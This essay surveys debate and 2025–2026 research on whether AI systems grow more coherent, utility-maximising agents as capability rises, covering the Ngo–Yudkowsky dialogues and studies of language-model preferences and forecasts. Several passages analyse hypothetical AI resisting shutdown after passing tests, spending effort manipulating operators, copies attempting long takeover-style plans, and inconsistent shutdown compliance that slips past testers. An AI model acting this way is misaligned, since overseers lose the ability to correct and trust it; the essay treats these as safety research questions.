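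DragonGod describes all this as low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether systems become more coherent with longer training. The evidence from animals is stronger against a single simple goal than against expected utility in the weak, as-if sense, because one utility function can give weight to play, friendship and love. It is harder to fit a utility function to values that shift with context, as when a person wants to save money every morning and spend it every evening. But DragonGod accepts that agents tend to avoid dominated strategies, so we should expect this person to correct at least the shifts that keep losing them money.

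One reader of the essay proposed a middle position, in which agents resolve the inconsistencies in what they currently care about but don't become maximisers in everything, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their existing preferences oppose. DragonGod made a similar point by asking another reader whether they would take a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximiser. If most agents would refuse the pill, they might become more coherent but stop well short of maximising expected utility.

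### Why planning needs some coherence

Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that coherence is part of what makes a plan work, so an agent can't become good at planning without acquiring some. He gave the example of someone who trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. The three trades together achieve nothing except the loss of an apple. He argued that an agent has to stop undoing its own work to do difficult things ("stop stepping on your own feet"), and that training on difficult things will push it to do so.

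Soares expanded on this in notes between the sessions, arguing that if GPT-3 had been pressed for a detailed plan to do something very hard, the plan would have ignored circumstances, included impossible actions and worked against itself. In a good plan, the steps reinforce one another. Yudkowsky compared this to a long piece of correct arithmetic, which ends in a true statement about numbers even though nobody checks each step against all the numbers. Similarly, the parts of an agent could come to work together without any component that enforces consistency.

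On this account, coherence starts early and grows with competence. Explicit reflection on utility functions may come later. Yudkowsky thought people already begin to show the trend near the level of Einstein or von Neumann, who "knew about, and indeed helped generalize, utility functions".

Von Neumann is weak evidence, because someone can understand utility theory and still choose inconsistently. In a comment on Ngo's summary, Yudkowsky himself wrote that awareness of utility functions makes very little difference to how effective people are, since they are so bad at self-reflection.

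The rest of the reply is stronger, but it supports coherence only within a task. An engineer won't finish the bridge if she keeps buying steel and selling it back at a loss, but she can still finish it if she prefers known odds to unknown ones or has no preference between the egg and the album. We should therefore expect an agent's plans to become consistent in the ways its hardest tasks require, and we can infer much less about its other choices.

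Ngo also argued that if human-level agents have so many oddities, early AI systems are more likely to have them than Yudkowsky's theory suggests. Yudkowsky called humans "broken things", and said that if creatures that worked even worse could build computers, the conversation would be happening at their level instead. I think this remark supports Ngo's argument, because the first AI system to reach any threshold will probably be only just good enough to reach it, as humans were only just good enough to build computers.

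Yudkowsky answered that the threshold that matters is much higher. He thought that avoiding disaster would require a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and that an AI capable of this would have to be noticeably better than any human at designing nanotechnology. Ngo hoped that less capable systems could help enough, for instance by doing alignment research. So part of their disagreement is about which stage matters, rather than how coherent systems will be at that stage.

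Ngo thought Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake before. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the better design to improve itself again. AI then became far more capable without recursive self-improvement. In his second dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that his old arguments still held for the stage they were about, but that other things were also true and had happened first. Ngo was suggesting almost exactly the same thing about coherence.

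When Ngo pressed for advance predictions, Yudkowsky predicted that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and will roughly multiply the two when it divides limited resources between competing plans. Researchers can test this on real systems, but "many novel problems" is nearly as vague as "sufficiently capable".

### When is an inconsistency worth fixing?

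A simple model shows how coherence could come both early and late. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Assume that whatever improves the agent, whether its developers, a training process or the agent itself, removes a violation of the axioms once the accumulated losses exceed the cost of removing it. If a violation occurs in a fraction $f$ of decisions, loses an amount $c$ each time and costs $K$ to remove, it lasts for about

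$$n = \frac{K}{fc}$$

decisions. A violation that loses $50 in every tenth decision costs an average of $5 per decision, so it repays a $1,000 fix after 200 decisions. One that loses a cent in every thousandth decision repays the same fix only after 100 million.

An agent that made 1,000 decisions a day would reach the first figure in about five hours and the second, 100 million, in about 274 years. At that rate, a million copies of an AI system would together reach 100 million in about two and a half hours, if someone added up the losses across all the copies and could fix them all at once. Human experience may therefore be a poor guide to how soon small inconsistencies would disappear from a widely used AI system.

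The model also shows why an observer who measures an agent's losses could judge it more coherent than one who tests its choices for violations. Suppose an agent has seven violations, each costing $1,000 to remove. The worst loses $5 per decision, the next loses 50 cents, and each of the rest loses a tenth as much as the one before. After 200 decisions the worst is gone, which eliminates 90% of the continuing losses. After 2,000 decisions, 99% of the losses are gone, but five of the seven violations remain, and the last survives for 200 million decisions.

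Some violations would never disappear. If a violation never causes a loss, as with the grocery shoppers' cycles, $c$ is zero and there is no benefit to fixing it. A violation also persists if the agent retires before the losses add up.

Greater capability can make a violation disappear sooner. Suppose a more capable system handles larger sums, so it loses a dollar instead of a cent each time the small violation occurs, and finding the fix costs only $10. The violation then lasts for 10,000 decisions instead of 100 million. But a more capable system also faces new kinds of decision, and may be inconsistent about them at first. If new violations appear faster than old ones disappear, the system can keep improving without ever becoming fully coherent.

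The model leaves out foresight. An agent that could predict its losses would fix the large violation at once if it expected to make more than 200 decisions. The model also assumes that someone can trace each loss to its cause, which may be much harder for a one-cent loss than for a $50 loss.

### Three courses of development

To say when the pattern becomes visible, we need to decide what would count as seeing it. *What do people mean when they say that something will become more ...*, a post about what it takes to resemble a utility maximiser, points out that counting violated axioms is a coarse measure, because there are only four. It suggests looking for preferences that stay the same over time and don't change with trivial details. For example, a researcher could offer an AI system the same trade on different days and in different words. This test isn't enough, because a chess program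 that always preferred the move listed in a fixed table would pass even if it played badly.

A reader of the post added that the answer depends on the observer. Most people can describe a superhuman Go program as playing to win, but someone who knows that it mishandles certain circular formations has to add an exception. Ordinary users may therefore see an AI system as a maximiser long before researchers do, because researchers know where to look for exceptions.

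It would be most convenient if coherence grew gradually with capability. Researchers could then measure it in each new system and extrapolate, and most of what they learned about aligning one system would carry over to the next. Soares thought much of the disagreement came down to whether people would have a long period like this to learn from. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between AI of roughly human ability and AI that could destroy the world if someone ran it on more hardware, though he said his view didn't rule out a longer period. People have now had five years with systems increasingly more capable than GPT-3, which is some of the time Ngo hoped for, but that doesn't mean the lessons from these systems will carry over to later ones.

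Even a gradual gain in consistency could look sudden. Suppose a plan has 500 steps and fails if any step undoes the others' work. If each step has a 1% chance of doing this, the plan succeeds about 0.7% of the time. At 0.5% per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 0.1% about 61%. Reliability per step would have risen only from 99% to 99.9%, but the system would have gone from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. Soares expected a "phase shift" once AI systems could make sufficiently deep plans, and gradual improvement of this kind could produce one without any jump in the underlying consistency. Researchers would need to measure the steps as well as the outcomes to get some warning.

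A different kind of sharp change could occur when a system becomes able to examine and revise its own aims. According to Arbital, an advanced agent can be expected to learn of the coherence theorems and recognise the general pattern behind its separate mistakes, as people have. In the cost model, it could then remove many violations with one repair. Suppose it has a thousand violations, each of which loses a cent once every thousand decisions. Together they lose an average of one cent per decision, so a single $1,000 repair that removed them all would pay for itself after 100,000 decisions. A $1,000 repair that removed only one of them would take 100 million decisions to do so.

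Tests on earlier systems would then give little warning, and some of their lessons might stop applying. For example, a system might accept being shut down and also want to finish its task, with no settled ranking of the two. It might accept shutdown in every test, but if it later resolved the conflict in favour of the task, those results would no longer apply. A reader of *Contra “Strong Coherence”* raised a similar worry, that the best-behaved design people can find might be incoherent, and they would have to hope that it stayed well behaved after it made itself coherent.

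Learning the theorems would not be enough to turn an agent into an expected utility maximiser. People have known them since the 1940s and haven't become maximisers, perhaps because they can't edit their own preferences. An AI system might be able to retrain itself or ask its developers to retrain it. Researchers could study this early by letting a weaker system revise its own inconsistent choices under supervision and recording which preferences it keeps.

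A system might also become powerful before it becomes coherent. Arbital allows for this exception, in which nothing has strongly optimised the powerful agent. Ngo's argument is strongest in this case. Early systems and the first powerful ones would be incoherent in similar ways, so experience with the early systems would help people manage the powerful ones, and theorems about ideal agents would add little. Observers would also learn little about a system's power by testing its coherence.

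The difficulty comes later, if the powerful system becomes coherent when people can no longer correct it. One critic of DragonGod's essay compared waiting for strongly coherent agents to appear with waiting for a rocket to reach space before working out how to steer it. The comparison depends on people having only one chance. They would have more if they could safely stop and retrain the system when it began to change.

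### Does incoherence make a system safe?

A system that isn't yet coherent may still be dangerous, though its incoherence offers some protection. Ngo observed that running a company requires memory, motivation and coherence over long periods, and seizing power presumably does too. A system that makes a fatal error in 1% of its steps would fail at more than 99% of 500-step plans, and people might notice the failures and intervene.

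The same system would succeed at about 82% of 20-step plans, and some harmful plans are short. It might also get many attempts. If 1,000 copies each tried the 500-step plan, their failures were independent and nobody stopped them, six or seven would probably succeed. The protection that incoherence gives therefore depends on the length of the plan, the number of attempts and how closely people are watching.

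A system could also be dangerous without being wholly devoted to a harmful aim. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a planner that would spend 99% of its time on its assigned problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Ngo hoped that training could produce this sort of imbalance. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to design nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. Manipulating people is not the same as killing them, but a capable system could do a great deal of harm with a small share of its effort.

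Inconsistency also makes a system harder to check. Suppose a system obeys 99 of 100 wordings of a shutdown instruction and resists the other. A tester who tries 20 of them at random has an 80% chance of missing the one it resists. If the system treated every wording alike, a single test would be enough.

An incoherent agent could also build a coherent one. A critic of DragonGod argued that agents with shifting values might build a strong optimiser without changing their own values, just as people are trying to build AI systems unlike themselves. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a competent utility maximiser, and that current training methods don't produce them. The critic replied that someone could put a capable mind inside a loop that scores its plans and picks the best. This would be inefficient, but it doesn't sound impossible, and a more capable AI might find a better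 way.

The converse inference, that a coherent system must be dangerous, fails too, since a chess program can be consistent about nothing but the board.

Ngo suggested a more general system that could still be fairly safe. Given a hypothetical situation and a goal, it would work out a plan, but it would have no aims of its own in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would be somewhat less dangerous if someone could build it. But he pointed out that a user could give it the actual world as the hypothetical situation, and its plans would then be as effective as those of an agent that wanted the goal. Carrying out a plan that killed the operators in the hypothetical situation might kill the real ones too.

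## Do the preferences and probabilities of language models become more coherent as models improve?

If coherence grows gradually with capability, stronger systems should be more coherent than weaker ones on the same tests. Language models suit this kind of study because they don't remember their answers from separate sessions, so a researcher can ask the same question a hundred times, reword it, or swap the order of the options. Several groups have run such tests, and they agree that more capable models choose more consistently between very different outcomes. On harder tests, however, models of every size contradict themselves.

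### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to choose between two outcomes at a time, replying with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the outcomes in both orders to estimate how likely each model was to choose one outcome over another.

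They then looked for a utility function that fitted these probabilities. Their method gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and lets its utility vary from one occasion to the next with variance $v_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. For example, if the average utility of $x$ is 1 higher than that of $y$ and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

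Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on held-out choices and found that they predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. They also drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle, which was less than 1% of the time for the largest models. A model that decided each pair by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible ways to decide the three pairs form a cycle.

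More recent models show the same trend even when they have to do the task they choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks, such as sorting a short or a long list alphabetically, and made them start on the one they picked. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to GPT-5.4. The more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

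### Why a good fit is a weak test

Most pairs drawn at random from a list of 500 outcomes are easy to decide, so a model can be very inconsistent about the close ones without producing many cycles. Suppose a model ranks all 500 consistently, except that it chooses at random between any two outcomes within 25 places of each other. Almost 10% of its preferences are arbitrary, but only about 0.4% of sets of three outcomes form a cycle, and a utility function would still predict about 95% of its choices.

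The fitted function also has a separate number for each outcome, and nothing connects the numbers for related outcomes. If a model prefers a kayak to a parrot, we can't infer from the fit whether it would prefer a better kayak to the same parrot.

A good fit to survey choices also doesn't show how a model will behave outside the survey. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models from the generation of GPT-5.4 mini, and these predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked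 one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better.

Forced choices can't reveal preferential gaps either, such as the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive, and interpreted this as a form of completeness. But language models tend to give definite answers even when they have no basis for them. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models read a description of someone's incomplete preferences and had to say which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the description didn't settle the question, they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they got the matching questions right when it did. *Mind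 the Gap* (2026) partly addresses this by letting models answer "Equal" or "Depends" as well as choose an action. Even then, distinguishing a gap from a tie would require sweetening one of the options.

### When one option gets better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran something close to a sweetening test. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three worse and three better variations of each, making a ladder with seven steps. A ladder about wildlife, for instance, might run from saving a few animals to saving a whole species. They discarded ladders whose order was doubtful, which left 100. They compared every step with the same 30 outcomes, asking about each pair 20 times.

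If a model prefers step four to a kayak, and step five to step four, it should also prefer step five to the kayak. So the share of times it chooses the step over the kayak should never fall as the steps improve. Each model produced 100 × 30 = 3,000 curves of this share, and Ajayi and colleagues counted how many never fell. They tested several models both with reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before it answers, and without it.

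| Model | Curves that never reversed, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped in five of these six cases, most where the score was lowest. Size made much less difference. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, slightly beat GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent.

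When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. They contradicted themselves only when they compared the steps with other outcomes.

This test is strict because a curve fails if it dips even once, by a single choice out of 20, and most of the curves were close to a steady rise. It is also lenient because a completely flat curve passes. A model that rejects all seven steps every time is perfectly coherent if the other outcome really is better than all of them, but a model can also score well because its choices hardly respond to the steps. The average curves for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat, and with reasoning only 58% of its curves showed a clear trend, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also reduced this share in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of its apparent benefit may come from flatter curves.

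The reversals were most common on contested subjects. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about human life and other species never reversed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suspect the models are reproducing real disagreements in their training text.

### Several rankings in one model

If so, a model might answer like one author on one occasion and like another on the next. Its overall preferences could then be circular, like those of the company board of Alice, Bob and Carol, even if every answer came from a consistent ranking.

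Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found inconsistent choices in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The inconsistencies were too large and too regular to be random errors around a single ranking, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' answers better than one ranking did.

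Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that random error affects every item equally. The utility functions in *Utility Engineering* let some outcomes' utilities vary more than others, so they could explain some of the milder irregularities. But neither approach can explain a cycle in the language model's usual choices, such as usually choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Newer models did not consistently need fewer rankings. The newer and larger Gemma 4 31B needed fewer than Gemma 3 12B for the moral dilemmas (one rather than about two) but more for the jokes (about three rather than one).

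*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) also found that models' choices were only partly coherent. It gave five models 12 sets of moral choices each, varying the seriousness of the cases and the order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets, including 10 of the 12 for GPT-5.2, the most for any model.

Even a model with one consistent ranking may be inconsistent about how much better one option is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a customer to six models and asked what that customer would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If both flights have the same listed price, the second would need a $100 discount for the traveller to be indifferent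 between them. If the model answers $60 when asked for that discount, it still ranks the flights the same way, but no single set of dollar values fits its answers. Ford and colleagues found large contradictions of this kind in all three domains, even after averaging repeated answers. A program that uses such figures to buy things for people could therefore make different purchases depending on how it asked the question.

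### Choices between gambles

A ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't show how a model treats chance, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated the utility of each lottery from the models' choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The average difference was smaller in larger models, including when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

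In one respect, though, the larger models moved towards inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and another sum after a delay, and found that larger models fitted a hyperbolic discount curve more closely. Under one such curve, a payment $n$ months away is worth its amount divided by $1 + 0.1n$. An agent with this curve prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which is worth $982. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months, worth $470, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $455. If it applies the same curve a year later, it will prefer the $1,000, so a trader could charge it once to swap the $1,000 for the $1,080 and again to swap back. The experiment always offered the $1,000 immediately, so it did not observe any such reversal.

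Several 2026 studies tested the expected utility axioms more directly. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models from several families questions based on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. One of the reasoning models, Qwen3 4B, accepted a gamble almost exactly when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount on offer. But it was also strongly averse to gambles with unknown odds, which Elga and Gustafsson showed leaves an agent open to a money pump. A prompt telling it to feel mild fear was enough to make it refuse every gamble.

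*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found a similar divide between leading reasoning models and conversational ones. The reasoning models' choices between gambles were close to those of a rational economic agent, and a four-parameter formula predicted them almost perfectly. The conversational models were less predictable, and GPT-4.1 chose almost at random when the gambles involved losses.

Language models can be consistent in some ways without reasoning first. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments by giving a one-letter answer. The models scored at or near the maximum for transitivity, continuity and choosing investments that were plainly better. But moving an investment within the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment worse than both others could also change how strongly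 a model preferred one of the original two, though this seldom changed its choice unless it was nearly indifferent between them.

Buchanan and Foster counted a model as having complete preferences if it answered with one of the letters on the menu, so their test doesn't rule out preferential gaps. All twelve models were risk-averse to different degrees, while Tak and colleagues' reasoning model chose by average payoff. Both attitudes are consistent with maximising expected utility. A model might therefore fit one utility function when it answers immediately and another when it reasons first. If so, describing it as a maximiser would also require saying whether it reasons before answering.

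### Betting against a model's forecasts

Probabilities are easier to test than preferences, because the logical relations between events are known in advance. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events these ranges can form, such as "zero or higher" or "not in the lowest range". They asked each question in a separate session so that the model couldn't see its other answers.

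They measured incoherence by arbitrage profit, the most a bettor could be sure of winning per unit staked if the model's probabilities were the prices. If the model gives event $i$ the probability $p_i$, and the bettor stakes $b_i$ on it (a negative number means a bet against), the arbitrage profit is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \leq 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i),$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens under outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the stakes that give the best result in the worst case. Dragonevskiy's measure works in the same way, but limits how many statements the bettor can combine.

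In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. If bets are priced at these probabilities, a bettor can buy one on each narrow range and sell one on the wide range, with each bet paying a third of a unit if the return falls in its range. If the return falls in the wide range, the payout from one of the narrow bets covers what the bettor owes on the wide one. If it falls outside, no bet pays out. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, which is (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.011 units.

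The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The newest or most capable models were not necessarily the most coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, did better than the more recent Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 models. The correlation is with accuracy at this task, where a contradiction is itself a source of error.

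Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes forecasts incoherent. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt made forecasts much less coherent, in some cases raising the arbitrage profit about tenfold. A user's comment that they felt optimistic and a guess from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting did the most damage, but even a remark about having had coffee that morning made a significant difference. Adding relevant information, in the form of a news headline about the company, also made the forecasts less coherent, as did asking questions that linked two stocks or several days.

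The model gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, so these contradictions were not random slips, and averaging its answers helped only a little. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in a single prompt, the arbitrage profit fell almost to zero. The contradictions came from answering one question without considering the others, as in Arbital's example of the theorem and the lemma.

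### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Newest models tested | Where coherence was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o | In larger and more capable models |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | In more capable models |
| Ajayi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly with reasoning, but not in larger models |
| Chawla and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B | No clear pattern |
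| Andrews and Sarkar | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 | In more accurate forecasters, but not always in newer models |

Wang and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues both tested GPT-5.4, so the age of the models can't explain their disagreement. The way they scored consistency explains more. A cycle test covers three choices at a time, but a ladder fails if any of its six upward steps is reversed. If each step independently had an 8% chance of reversal, only about 61% of ladders would pass, which is close to the average of 59.5% across Ajayi and colleagues' 16 model configurations.

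The studies also treat the effects of wording and order differently. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, and Wang and colleagues corrected for a model's tendency to favour one position. Both adjustments make sense for finding out what a model prefers overall. But a user gets one answer to one wording, and a trader who knew that the model favoured one position could choose the order that suited him.

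Wang and colleagues compared models that differed enormously in general ability, which makes even a loose relationship easy to see. Three versions of GPT-5.4 are much more alike, so differences in how OpenAI trained them could easily outweigh the effect of size. Many of the most capable models also reason before they answer, so a study that doesn't test them with reasoning both on and off may attribute to capability an improvement that came from reasoning.

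Some tests are also too easy to show whether newer models are more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Its choices scored above 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. Later models could hardly improve on that score, yet it would not justify calling GPT-3.5 an expected utility maximiser.

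The results support a limited version of the claim that coherence rises with capability. Very weak models often contradict themselves, and stronger ones avoid the most obvious contradictions. Among the strongest models, reasoning and the details of training seem to affect coherence more than size does. None of these studies covers the flagship models released in the last months of 2026, so they can't show whether this is still true.

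### Training for coherence

Researchers have also started to train models to be coherent, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Andrews proposes penalising a model during training whenever its answers violate the axioms. No human has to judge which answers are right, because a program can generate the questions and check the answers against one another. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, list several projects that train models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail, and they expect such training to make models' goals and personalities more coherent.

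Coherence can also improve when nobody is aiming for it. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its contradictions also became less exploitable. We would expect this from the argument from optimisation pressure, since contradictory forecasts score worse than consistent ones could.

In half of Dragonevskiy's runs, a small model trained directly against an exploiter avoided exploitation by giving uninformative answers. Adding a training term that rewarded probabilities matching the facts prevented this without making the model less accurate at its tasks. But a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, combined very low incoherence with almost total confidence in most answers. A model that is certain of everything can easily avoid contradicting itself, so a fall in arbitrage profit could reflect overconfidence rather than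 better judgement.

If developers adopt these methods, later models will probably do better on coherence tests, but the improvement will be weaker evidence that capability alone makes models coherent. Coherence also leaves open which preferences a model has, since a cautious investor and a reckless one can both be perfectly coherent. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have whatever degree of risk aversion they specified, and its choices between investments then closely matched each target.

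## Does behaviour on long tasks come to look like the pursuit of one goal?

A language model can rank outcomes consistently in a survey and still not act on that ranking. Zhou and Ackerman's models worked no harder for the outcomes they ranked highest. In most preference tests, each question starts a new session and the model gives one short answer. An agent that works on a software bug for 100 steps reads its own earlier output at every step, so one odd choice can influence all the later ones. The agent might lose track of the goal, give up halfway or settle for something easier, and none of this would show up in a list of its preferences.

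### Are smarter things messier?

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published an essay arguing that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. His evidence was a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence.

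In the survey, the second group judged both how well a single fixed utility function explained each entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. These can differ. For example, a woman who takes up acrobatics, chess and beekeeping is hard to describe with one simple goal, but her hobbies needn't interfere with one another. The survey also measured only the opinions of eleven people.

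*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same pattern in AI systems. It examines whether a system that does something unintended is consistently pursuing the wrong goal or just behaving inconsistently.

### Splitting up the error

Their method is to give a model the same task at least 30 times and compare its results with the correct one. The average error then splits into two parts:

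$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

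Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. They used difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

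They found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, but even among attempts at the same question, those with longer-than-median reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones. Both groups were about equally accurate.

This comparison controls for difficulty but doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. One critic suggested that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the questions might explain the pattern, rather than the models.

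When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it much more, because averaging $E$ independent attempts divides the variance by $E$. But an agent can't average over several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

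### Learning to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was shaped like a long, narrow bowl, but in four dimensions. The models learned from 20,000 recorded descents. Each model then had to descend on its own from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each.

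Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. This suggests that a system can acquire a goal well before it becomes a good optimiser.

The models always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so their descents involved no randomness and the variance must have come from differences between starting points. "Inconsistent" here therefore doesn't mean that a model behaved differently when it faced the same situation twice. As a critic pointed out, the smaller models' bias came from a lack of skill, so it is little evidence about systems that skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

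### How the share can mislead

Suppose one system has an error of 0.20, of which 0.05 is variance. Its error-incoherence is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. A better system has an error of 0.05, of which 0.03 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 60%. The second system has less variance and a quarter of the error, but by this measure it is more than twice as incoherent.

In the software tests, the measure has a simple interpretation. If a model passes a particular test with probability $p$, its error is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so

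$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

An agent that passes 90% of the time therefore scores 90% on this measure, and one that passes 10% of the time scores 10%, although their results vary equally. Across a set of tests, the measure is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the agent tried again. This is useful, but an agent that improves slightly on every test can look more incoherent.

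This doesn't explain away the finding about long tasks. The score rose in software repairs that took more actions, even though those repairs had more failed tests, which would tend to lower it.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique posted soon after the paper appeared, illustrates the general objection with an extreme case. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, over 99% of its error is variance. But the model rarely makes errors, so its incoherence is no reason to expect it not to pursue goals its users oppose. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

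The critic also argued that the paper emphasised its results selectively, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of questions. The critic accepts that the paper could have honestly reported that incoherence rises with task length.

One of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post, and now describe the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding and the effect of model size as inconsistent.

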